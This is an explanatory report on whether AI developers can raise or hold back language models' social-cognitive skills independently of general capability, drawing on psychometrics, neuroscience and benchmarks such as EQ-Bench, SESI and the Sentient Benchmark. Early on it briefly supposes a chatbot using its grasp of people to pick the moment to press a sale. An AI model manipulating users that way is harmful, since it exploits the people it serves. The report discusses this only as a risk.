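# Can AI developers advance social skills separately from general capability?

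## What are social-cognitive skills, and what would make them separate from general capability?

Social-cognitive skills are the abilities to understand, predict and respond to people. Psychologists have studied them in people for decades, and in the 2020s computer scientists began studying them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This report covers three of these skills. Theory of mind is working out what someone believes, wants or intends, including when their beliefs are false. Emotional intelligence is recognising and understanding emotions, and using that understanding to respond well. User modelling is inferring the traits, knowledge, mood or aims of the person using the system.

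The same models also write code, solve equations and answer questions about chemistry. General capability is what performance on many such unrelated tasks has in common. A developer might be able to advance a model's social-cognitive skills, or hold them back, without much changing its general capability. Alternatively, these skills might be by-products of competence with language.

The question comes from a technology policy idea called differential development. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that societies can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. He counted technologies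 that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, with some exceptions. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, add that the policy works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and someone can change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. Whether anyone can foresee the effects of social-cognitive skills is contested, since the skill that helps a chatbot notice despair could also help it pick the moment to press a sale. Whether developers can change the timing depends on whether these skills can be separated from general capability. If a model's grasp of people comes automatically with its grasp of everything else, a developer can only speed up or slow down AI as a whole.

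### The three skills

The standard illustration of theory of mind is a story that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket. Getting there takes two facts about Sally, as Leslie (2000) explained: she wants the marble, and she believes that it is where she left it. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is and has left Sally's belief out of account. Psychologists call this a first-order question, because it concerns one person's belief about the world. A second-order question concerns one person's belief about another person's belief, and a single extra event makes the story hard enough to need one. Suppose that Sally,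 on her way out, glances through the window and sees Anne move the marble, and that Anne does not notice her. (The device comes from *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, where a boy called Murat watches a girl called Ayla hide some chocolate.) The answers now change:

| Question | Sally sees nothing | Sally watches unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | Box | Box |
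| Where will Sally look? (first-order) | Basket | Box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? (second-order) | Basket | Basket |

In the right-hand column, "box" is the correct answer to two questions and the wrong answer to the last. A child who answers "box" to the last question may be reporting either where the marble is or what Sally actually believes, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Typically developing children pass first-order tasks at age three or four and second-order tasks at about six, according to *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*.

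Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two things it could mean for a language model to have this skill. When a person observes actions *A* and infers mental states *M* from them, the person computes some function *f* from *A* to *M*. A model given the same *A* computes its own function *f′* and arrives at *M′*. Having the skill could mean that the model's answers match the person's (*M′* = *M*), or that it reaches them in the same way (*f′* = *f*). For example, a lookup table and the method taught at school can both give 56 for seven times eight, but they get there differently. Similarly, a model might pass the Sally and Anne test because its training text contained the story many times, a worry that applies to much of the testing in this field. The distinction also matters for separability, because whether social reasoning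 and general reasoning share machinery inside a model is a question about *f′*, which test scores alone cannot settle.

Emotional intelligence overlaps with theory of mind, because feelings are mental states, but it also includes how one uses what one infers about them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from psychology that covers monitoring one's own and others' feelings, telling them apart, and using this information to guide thought and action. Suppose a man loses a promotion to a friend, writes "Really happy for her!" to the office, and then says nothing for the rest of the day. An emotionally intelligent colleague infers that he is probably both happy for her and disappointed, and does not ask him to organise her promotion party.

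User modelling applies the same kind of inference to the person using the system. For example, someone might paste twelve lines of homework into a chatbot, ask what "indentation error" means, and apologise twice for asking. The chatbot could guess that the user is a student, a beginner, and a bit anxious. A good reply would fix the one line and explain it in ordinary words. The Sally and Anne story is complete and has a correct answer, whereas a real user gives scattered clues and may never confirm or deny the guess. User modelling also includes inferring facts that are not mental states, such as age or profession, which the user may not have wanted to reveal.

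### Understanding, warmth and the wish to help

Calling a chatbot "empathetic" can mean several things. Psychologists divide empathy into a cognitive part, understanding what another person thinks and feels, and an affective part, sharing the feeling. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested eleven language models on both. In one of the cognitive tests, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, respondents work out what someone in a described situation would feel. GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, scored 0.80 out of 1, against 0.71 for a group of psychology students. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which the paper used to measure the affective part, GPT-4o scored 14 and undergraduates about 44. The second comparison deserves less weight because the questionnaire is a self-report, which shows how GPT-4o describes itself but not how it would treat a grieving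 user.

Neither test covers style, meaning whether the words sound warm, or whether the speaker wants to help. A practised swindler reads his victim accurately and sounds charming, but has no wish to help her. A surgeon with a brusque manner may read a patient just as well and badly want to help. Training a chatbot to open with "That sounds really hard" changes its style, but might not change anything else.

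Wanting to help is a disposition, meaning something a model tends to do unprompted, while an ability is what it can do at its best. Psychological testing has long separated the two. Ye and colleagues write that cognitive tests score speed and accuracy, with higher scores indicating better performance, while personality tests measure typical behaviour. They also caution that such terms, when applied to a language model, refer to measurable patterns in its responses and imply nothing about inner experience. "Wanting to help" refers here to such a pattern. The three skills defined above are abilities, and most of the dispute over their dangers concerns the dispositions that might direct them.

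### How researchers test the skills

In the tests that are easiest to run, the respondent answers questions about a story. Besides the Sally and Anne story, there is the "unexpected contents" task, in which a character sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and the respondent must say what the character believes is inside. A second group of tests requires judgements about social situations. One of these, the Strange Stories test that Williams and Rosman used, covers misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion. In others, the respondent judges what someone should do in an awkward situation, and experts' ratings serve as the answer key.

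Researchers can also test these skills through conversation. They have a second language model play a user with a hidden profile, such as a novice investor with a sick parent, and check what the model under test works out about that user or how well it fits its advice to them. Ye and colleagues describe a related system, SOTOPIA, that places several language-model agents in open-ended social encounters to measure their social intelligence.

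Story questions are easy to run by the thousand, and a computer can mark them. But the model may have seen the same questions, or close variants, in training, so testers need a held-out test that differs from the training material to distinguish a general skill from a memorised pattern. Conversations are closer to real use but harder to standardise, mark and repeat. They also mix ability with disposition. If a model doesn't attend to the user's feelings when nobody has told it to, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not have used it.

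### How developers build a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far:

P(next token | all earlier tokens; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, typically billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of books, articles and websites. The model predicts each next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts θ to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The developer doesn't teach false belief directly, but the text is full of novels, quarrels and advice columns, and the model will be better at continuing "Sally came back and looked in the" if its parameters somehow encode what Sally saw. This is the most obvious reason to suspect that general competence at language brings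 social-cognitive skills with it, without separate training.

Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training then shapes how it behaves. The developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of example answers, or has people rate its outputs and trains on the ratings. A common method is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a higher reward score more likely. Because developers choose what to reward, they can deliberately target a social skill in post-training, which they seldom do in pretraining.

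Even if the parameters then stay fixed, the developer still has some control. Instructions and examples placed ahead of the user's message change the model's behaviour, and software around the model can block certain inputs or outputs.

### Four senses of "separate"

People who disagree about whether social skill is separate from general capability are often talking about different things. There are at least four claims that one could test:

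1. Score divergence: some models do well on social tests and poorly on general ones, or the reverse.
2. Selective improvement: training can raise a social skill while other skills stay about where they were.
3. Selective removal: a developer can lower or delete a social skill while other skills stay about where they were.
4. Withheld use: a developer can stop a model that has the skill from using it.

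These kinds of separation call for different evidence. To look for score divergence, researchers compare many models on many tests, and the comparison is only as good as the choice of tests. A false-belief story might be hard because it involves a mind, or just because the story is complicated. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes how Debbie Zaitchik addressed this problem in 1990. In her version, Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The child still has to set aside what they know and reason from an outdated representation of the world, but there is no belief to work out. A test of social skill needs a comparison test like this, which is equally difficult but doesn't involve minds. To show selective improvement, researchers need to compare results on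 held-out social and non-social tests before and after the intervention. For selective removal, they can use ablation, which means disabling or replacing part of the network to see which abilities suffer, or they can try to train the skill away. The test of withheld use is whether a determined user can still get the behaviour.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer has three models and scores each out of 100 on a set of general tests and a set of social ones, then works further on the middle model:

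| Model | General | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 41 |
| Medium | 60 | 62 |
| Large | 80 | 79 |
| Medium, after training on social dialogues | 60 | 75 |
| Trained Medium, with the network parts most active in social tests disabled | 38 | 44 |
| Trained Medium, instructed never to guess at thoughts or feelings | 60 | 20 |
| Trained Medium, with that instruction lifted | 60 | 75 |

Across the three original models, the social score follows the general score almost exactly, so there is no score divergence. Extra training raised the social score by 13 points without changing the general score, so selective improvement holds. Both results can be true, just as height and weight rise together across people even though anyone can gain weight without growing taller. The pattern among the models that developers happened to build doesn't show that social skill is only a by-product of general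 capability, or determine what developers could build by trying.

Selective removal fails in the example, perhaps because the disabled parts keep track of who did what in any text, including a chemistry problem. The example does show withheld use, at least until someone lifts the instruction. A tester who saw only the score of 20 might have reported that the skill was gone. Real results will be less clear-cut, because "about where they were" is a matter of degree. If the extra training had lowered the model's general capability by three points, some people would still call the improvement selective.

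Different policies also depend on different claims. A developer who wants to speed up social-cognitive skills needs only selective improvement. Holding them back is harder, because declining to train for them achieves little if pretraining already supplies most of the skill. The developer must then rely on selective removal or withheld use.

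## Are social skill and general intelligence separate in people?

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that the ability to understand and manage people, which he called social intelligence, is distinct from intelligence with ideas and with mechanical things. Scores on early written tests of social intelligence correlated so closely with verbal intelligence that critics doubted the tests measured anything new. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, thought social intelligence was just general intelligence applied to social situations.

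People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whatever the subject. Psychologists use statistics to extract what the tests have in common, which they call general intelligence, or *g*. It is the human counterpart of a language model's general capability.

### How closely the scores go together

Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018), in *General Intelligence (G), Act Scores, And Theory Of Mind*, tested something close to Wechsler's view on a convenience sample of college students. They estimated *g* from the students' English, maths and reading scores on the ACT, an American college admissions exam. Such exams are reasonably good stand-ins for *g*, according to Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018) in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*. Coyle and colleagues measured theory of mind with two tests. In the Reading the Mind in the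 Eyes Test, respondents see photographs of people's eyes and pick one of four words for what each person is feeling. In the other test, they read short stories about awkward incidents, such as a wrong guess at someone's age, and work out what the characters thought or felt. The researchers used the scores on these two tests to estimate a latent theory-of-mind factor, an unobserved quantity that would explain what the tests have in common.

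The path from *g* to this factor was 0.65. In other words, a student one standard deviation above average on *g* should be about 0.65 standard deviations above average on the factor. That looks like good news for Wechsler, but the two theory-of-mind tests correlated at only 0.27, so the factor captures little of either. If each test correlates with the factor to the same degree, that degree must be √0.27, or about 0.52, and the correlation between *g* and a single test should be

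0.65 × 0.52 ≈ 0.34

which is what Coyle and colleagues report. Squaring 0.34 gives the share of the variation in one test's scores that *g* accounts for, about 12%. The other 88% is some mixture of measurement error, skill at that particular kind of test, and perhaps social skill.

Coyle and colleagues also removed *g* from each ACT subtest, leaving only what was specific to that subject, such as maths. These remainders had almost no relation to theory of mind. They concluded that the link between *g* and theory of mind reflects "not much more than *g*", which doesn't mean that theory of mind itself is not much more than *g*. An exam in maths, English and reading is unlikely to reveal a separate social skill, so failing to find one there tells us little.

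In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) reanalysed a larger dataset that included Coyle's, with complete scores for 278 students. Using Coyle's method, they got a path of 0.57. They then dropped the assumption that *g* is an ability that causes people's scores and treated it as an index computed from them, much as a decathlon total is computed from results in ten events. In this version, English scores contributed most to predicting theory of mind, and maths scores contributed almost nothing. Students who were better at maths did slightly better on the theory-of-mind tests, but their English scores already accounted for the advantage. Navarro and colleagues infer that language largely explains the relationship. This may be partly due to the tests, since one consists of reading stories and the other requires knowing words like "contemplative".

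A later study complicates this. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, gave 203 American adults nine tests online. Three were theory-of-mind tests: the eyes test, a short-story test and the "director task", in which a character standing behind a set of shelves asks for "the small cup" and the respondent must ignore any cup that the character cannot see. The other six covered reasoning with unfamiliar problems and acquired knowledge. They included Raven's matrices, in which the respondent completes a pattern of abstract figures, and a test of synonyms. The correlations were:

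| | Short stories | Eyes test | Director task | Raven's matrices | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | – | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Eyes test | 0.24 | – | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Director task | 0.18 | 0.17 | – | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Each of the three theory-of-mind tests correlated more strongly with Raven's matrices, a wordless pattern puzzle, than with either of the other two. Language therefore can't fully explain their link with *g*. The earlier analysis may have missed this because the ACT has no equivalent of Raven's matrices.

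Navarro concludes that theory of mind is several related skills but is distinct from general intelligence. Her data support the first claim better than the second. When she did not fix the number of factors in advance, her analysis of the nine tests produced two, and the theory-of-mind tests fell on the same factor as the reasoning tests. A model with a separate theory-of-mind factor initially produced impossible correlations above 1, and after a correction it fitted barely better than the two-factor model. The director task offered a more direct check because it has a version without a director. In that version, respondents ignore objects on a red background, which requires the same self-control but not taking another person's point of view. Comparing the two versions would isolate the social part, but the analysis used only scores from the version with the director.

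Some of these tests may also be bad. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a "free" version of the eyes test in which only about 40% of responses even matched the official answer on whether the feeling was positive or negative. If people rely heavily on the four printed answer choices in the standard version, the test measures something other than reading eyes.

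Emotional intelligence tests give a similar result, at least those that score answers rather than asking people to rate themselves. The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (2023) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found a correlation of 0.33 between emotional and general intelligence, meaning they share about 11% of their variation. This figure needs some caution because the review covers it under ability tests but uses the word "trait", which usually means self-ratings. The correlation also varies greatly between tests, so the choice of test can make emotional intelligence look independent of reasoning or dependent on it. *QEPro*, which introduces an emotional intelligence test for managers, reports a correlation of 0.28 with a short form of Raven's matrices. It also lists 0.19 for the MSCEIT, the most widely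 used ability test of emotional intelligence, and 0.60 for a newer test, the GECo, against a different reasoning test.

A low correlation may also mean that a test is poor at telling people apart. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* recounts that critics have long asked whether a question about emotion can have an objectively correct answer. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) found that, on most of the MSCEIT's questions, the people with the highest estimated ability were not the most likely to choose the best answer. A test like that will correlate weakly with everything, including *g*. According to *TIE*, which introduces another test of emotional intelligence, the part of the MSCEIT on understanding emotions overlaps most with verbal intelligence. This is also the easiest part for researchers to give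 to a language model.

### Separate machinery in the brain

Two mental skills could rise and fall together across people while depending on different parts of the brain. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher looked for such a division in 2003 by scanning people as they read stories. Some stories required readers to infer what a character believed, and others required them to infer physical facts. Like Zaitchik's photograph, the physical stories served as a control because they required inference, but not about a mind. Regions that respond more to the belief stories make up what researchers now call the theory-of-mind network. The most selective of them is the right temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the right ear.

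Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) explain in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* that in adults this region does not respond to faces, voices, or tasks that are simply demanding. The language network, mostly in the left hemisphere, does not respond to arithmetic, computer code or social tasks. But most of the evidence came from artificial materials, so Paunov and colleagues used ordinary ones. They located both networks separately in each of 43 people, then played them stories, dialogues and silent films about people's thoughts, and a factual text that did not involve minds. If a network tracks some kind of content, its activity should rise and fall at the same moments in different people.

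Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked the stories and the silent films about equally well, but tracked the factual text only weakly. Activity in the language network tracked the factual text reliably, and tracked anything with words better than the silent films. This is strong evidence that the brain processes language and mental states differently even when they occur together. The separation isn't complete, though. Paunov and colleagues note earlier work in which the two networks' activity was partly synchronised while people followed a story. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the brain areas for theory of mind and for word meaning overlapped somewhat. It is unclear whether reasoning about minds needs the shared areas, or whether the sentences used to study meaning happened to be about people.

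A brain scan shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Brain damage is better evidence of that. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still reason about mental states if the test uses no words, and some autistic people have the reverse pattern, with good vocabulary and grammar but difficulty with theory of mind. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) objects to calling the aphasia in these case studies "severe". It argues that the patients had mainly lost grammar. They could still match single words to pictures well above chance, and may have kept enough inner speech to talk themselves through a problem.

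There is also a direct counterexample in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, where Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025) studied 14 people with a degenerative disease that impairs grammar first. The participants watched wordless videos and judged whether each ending made sense. When the ending depended on a character's false belief, patients were right 54.4% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 88.1% for 20 healthy people. When it depended only on physical causes, the groups did about equally well (86.4% and 88.0%). The patients who did badly on the false-belief videos also tended to be bad at repeating sentences such as "The nurses said that the flight is delayed". Such a sentence can be true even when the part after "that" is false, just as it can be true that someone believes something false. Ability to repeat other complex sentences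 did not predict the patients' scores.

In these results, reasoning about beliefs is separate from reasoning about physical events and more closely tied to grammar. The link to grammar is hard to interpret because the disease also impaired the patients' attention and working memory, which predicted their scores too. Peristeri and colleagues also had no brain scans to show how far the damage had spread. The earlier cases are still stronger evidence on whether an adult needs intact grammar to reason about beliefs, because a single person who manages without it shows that it isn't strictly necessary.

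### Learning about minds through language

In children, though, better language goes with better performance on false-belief tasks, as Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack found when they pooled the available studies in 2007. Both improve with age and schooling, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one helps the other. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* describes a more informative study, in which mothers talked through pictures with their two- to four-year-olds. The more a mother used words for thoughts and feelings, the better her child later did on a false-belief task, even after the researchers controlled for the child's age, earlier language and earlier theory of mind, and for the mother's education. The children's early theory of mind did not predict how much their mothers would later talk this way, which makes it less likely that perceptive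 children were prompting the conversation.

*Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* (2017) offers a way to reconcile this with the aphasia cases. Adults in the study attributed beliefs while doing a second task, and the results suggest that typical adults no longer rely on grammar to attribute beliefs. They need language in childhood to build the skill, but can then use it without language. Frank (2018), in *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind*, argues that theory of mind depends more on pragmatics than on grammar. Pragmatics is working out what a speaker means from context, as when "It's cold in here" is a request to shut the window.

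### What carries over to a system trained on text

The best reason to expect a similar division in a language model is that the division may come from the problem of reasoning about minds and not from the brain. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a theory of mind resembles a small programming language with "knows", "wants" and "thinks" built into it. A specialised language is less general, but it lets a programmer write shorter and faster programs with fewer mistakes. If people have specialised machinery for that reason, any system that often reasons about minds might benefit from it too. This is a proposal about how to describe such reasoning, and no experiment has shown that brains work this way. Even if they do, on this account the specialised language supplies only the logic of knowing and wanting, and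 facts about the world come from outside it. To predict where Sally will look for her marble, one has to know that marbles stay where people put them. A model with specialised social machinery could therefore get better at understanding people just by learning more about other things.

The best reason against applying this evidence to language models is that they acquire social skill so differently from people. Babies respond to other people's intentions before they can hold a conversation. In one experiment that Navarro describes, babies nine months and older reacted differently to an adult who was unable to hand them a toy than to one who was unwilling, but six-month-olds did not. Language then builds on this early ability. The adult with aphasia is therefore a poor guide to a model trained only on text. That patient lost grammar after decades of using it to learn about people, whereas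 the model can learn about them only through language.

This objection seems the stronger of the two, and it weakens the evidence from test scores more than the evidence from brain scans. *g* summarises differences among people, who have similar brains and mostly grow up around other people. Language models can differ enormously in size, in how much text they have seen and in what their developers trained them to do, so the correlation of about 0.34 between *g* and a theory-of-mind test in people is not an estimate of the correlation across models. The brain evidence at least shows that a skill can depend heavily on language while it is being learned and still end up with machinery of its own. Researchers have begun to investigate this possibility in language models by looking for circuits specific to theory of mind.

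## Do generally stronger models also understand people better?

Among people, general intelligence accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in scores on a single theory-of-mind test. Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, found a much stronger relationship in language models. Their scores on a new test of emotional understanding had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions on a wide range of academic subjects. This means the two sets of scores shared 94% of their variation. A few months later, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, reported a much weaker relationship on their own test, SESI, and concluded that social intelligence in language models is distinct from academic intelligence.

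The models in both studies are long out of date, but the reasons the studies disagree apply to newer comparisons too.

### Two tests that gave different answers

In EQ-Bench, a model reads a tense dialogue and predicts how one of the characters feels at the end. In one dialogue, Cecilia accuses an art critic called Brandon of shattering lives, and he replies that anyone who can't handle a critique is in the wrong industry. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels, each from 0 to 10. Software rescales the four ratings to add up to 10 and compares them with answers that Paech chose in advance:

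| Emotion | Model's rating | Rescaled | Reference answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dismissive | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

The differences add up to 4, so the question's score is 10 − 4 = 6. Paech chose the constant 10 so that a model answering at random would score about zero overall. The full test has 60 questions.

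Paech had expected a close relationship. He reasoned that people's emotional and general intelligence depend on a complex mix of genes and upbringing, whereas nearly all language models share one basic design and learn from huge, mixed collections of text. He also thought that working out what Brandon feels takes general comprehension and reasoning.

But Paech also listed agreement with broad exams like MMLU as a property he wanted in a benchmark, and he took the high correlation as a sign that EQ-Bench worked. By that standard, a test that isolated a separate emotional skill would have looked like a failure. Across the eight models in Paech's comparison with scores on both tests, EQ-Bench had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with SECEU, an earlier test of emotional understanding with a very similar question format. Paech attributes this to faults in SECEU, which is plausible, since SECEU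 placed Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, above the human average. Still, two tests of one skill should agree better with each other than either does with an academic exam.

SESI has 500 questions based on real dilemmas, each with four options. Xu and colleagues collected popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for relationship advice. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, condensed each post into a short situation and a question, then merged the five most popular replies into a "correct" answer. In one situation, a roommate's boyfriend has stayed for over a month and goes through the poster's belongings. The question is what the poster should do, and the correct answer involves the lease, the landlord and a lock on the bedroom door. One wrong option is that the poster probably feels violated, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

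GPT-3.5 came first with 55.2% and GPT-4 second with 54.4%, although GPT-4 was well ahead on MMLU (81.3 against 67.4). This does not clearly show that a stronger model can be no better at understanding people, because the gap is four questions out of 500 and could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 may also have had an advantage on a test whose answers it had written.

### How much a dozen models can show

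The correlation between SESI and MMLU is easy to recompute for twelve of the thirteen models:

| Model | MMLU | SESI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.3 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.4 | 55.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 63.7 | 38.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 62.1 | 42.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 46.7 | 36.9 |
| davinci | 34.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.5 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4 | 41.6 |
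| Vicuna 33B | 24.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 45.4 | 37.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.1 | 50.8 |

If *x* is a model's MMLU score and *y* its SESI score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across models, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The averages are 48.3 and 39.9. GPT-4 is 33.0 points above average on MMLU and 14.5 above on SESI, so it adds about 478 to the top line. Llama 2 7B is 21.9 below average on MMLU but 1.7 above on SESI, so it subtracts 37. Over all twelve models,

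r = 1540 / √(3628 × 2300) ≈ 0.53

(Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues give Mixtral 8x7B a SESI score of 46.4. Using that figure also gives 0.53.)

Davinci's SESI score of 0.4 is suspect, because a model that picked blindly among four options would score about 25. Davinci was the only OpenAI model in the list that wasn't post-trained to follow instructions, so it probably rarely gave an answer the marking software could read. Its score accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the SESI column. Without davinci, the correlation rises to 0.65.

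Even that figure is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.85 for the twelve models, and from 0.09 to 0.90 for the eleven, so the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. The true uncertainty is greater still, because the formula for the interval treats the models as independent, even though OpenAI built half of them and three are different sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

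Xu and colleagues rely less on the size of the correlation than on a comparison: academic tests correlate more strongly with one another than with SESI. This is a reasonable argument if the tests are equally precise. If SESI is noisier, it will correlate less with everything. Psychologists write this as

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. Suppose that social and academic skill in fact correlate at 0.9, that the academic test has a reliability of 0.9 and that the social test has one of 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.9 × √0.54, or 0.66. That is about the figure without davinci, in a world where the two skills nearly coincide.

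The general scores have problems too, because they depend on who measured them. Paech lists an MMLU score of 59.2 for Vicuna 33B, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 24.7, roughly what blind guessing would give. For Llama 2 70B, the figures are 63.0 and 42.5. Differences in how researchers word the questions and extract the answers could explain these gaps.

Seven models have scores on both EQ-Bench and SESI and an MMLU score in Paech's tables, which allows a fairer comparison. Across these seven, MMLU correlates with EQ-Bench at 0.96 and with SESI at 0.73, and the two social tests correlate with each other at 0.79. These numbers are rough because they come from only seven models, but they suggest that the two tests' results differ much less than the two papers' conclusions do.

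The correlation of 0.97 also depends on the wide range of models in Paech's sample, which ran from Oasst-Pythia 12B, with an MMLU score of 27, to GPT-4, with 86. Any test that requires a model to read a passage and follow instructions will separate those two, whatever its subject. Among the nine models with MMLU scores between 59 and 79, the correlation falls to 0.72, so general capability predicts EQ-Bench scores only moderately well among models of similar strength. For example, OpenChat 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B had nearly the same MMLU score (64.3 and 63.0), but OpenChat scored 37.1 on EQ-Bench and Llama 2 scored 51.6.

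### Scoring a conversation by the user's mood

EQ-Bench and SESI measure whether a model can pick or predict a good answer. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how a model would treat someone in distress. They had a second language model play the user, with an invented personality, background, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. One user might just want to vent, while another might want help with a moral dilemma without being judged.

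After each reply from the model under test, the simulated user answers a series of questions about how the reply made it feel and updates a mood score between 0 and 100. It then writes its next message to match that mood. The final mood score is the model's score for the conversation, and the Sentient Benchmark averages these scores over 100 conversations.

Zhang and colleagues compared 18 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see replies from two models and vote for the better one. From their figures, the correlation is 0.69, although they describe social cognition as "orthogonal" to general helpfulness, which in statistics would mean a correlation of zero. Models that Arena voters liked tended to leave the simulated user in a better mood, as one would expect, since voters respond partly to a model's manner. Arena also measures general capability less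 directly than an exam does.

The exceptions to the trend are large, though:

| Model | Arena rating | Sentient score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1363 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1358 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1354 | 32.9 |
| o1 | 1350 | 29.0 |

A nine-point difference in Arena rating means that voters would prefer GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.0 Flash only about 51% of the time, yet the simulated users responded far better to GPT-4.1. If the mood score measures what it should, this result is more likely to reflect a real divergence between the scores than the four-question gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

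Zhang and colleagues checked the mood scores in several ways. The scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. But DeepSeek-V3, the model that played the user, also filled in the questionnaire, so the agreement may partly reflect one model scoring consistently. Four people also read 100 conversation excerpts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall, and the simulator agreed with the majority 90% of the time. This is better evidence, but it covers only the direction of a single change in mood. When other models played the user, the rankings of the tested models were similar.

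Cheering someone up is not always the same as helping them, and none of these checks addresses this more basic problem. A friend who says that your ex was a monster and you did nothing wrong may improve your mood more than one who asks what happened. The Sentient score therefore mixes an ability (working out what the user wants) with a disposition (giving it to them).

The ranking also changed quickly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator to train a model in *RLVER*, and they report the top of the leaderboard as of 9 June 2025. An updated Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 82.4, up from 62.9 for the March version and ahead of GPT-4o with 79.9. OpenAI's o3 was fifth with 62.7. Wang and colleagues also tested the models in everyday conversations with no emotional problem to address. In these, o3 scored 83.0 and GPT-4o 80.9, so o3's weakness may be specific to comforting people.

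### Whether reasoning helps

o3 is a reasoning model: its developer trained it to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it replies. Such training has produced large gains in mathematics and code. If social understanding were just general reasoning applied to people, reasoning models should have a clear advantage on social tests as well. Zhang and colleagues' results include four comparisons within a developer's own range:

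| Without extended reasoning | Sentient score | With extended reasoning | Sentient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 31.8 | o1 | 29.0 |

The model with reasoning scored higher in three of the four comparisons and slightly lower in the last. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because users can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Claude scored 6.5 points higher with reasoning on. In the other comparisons, the developer may have changed much else between the two models.

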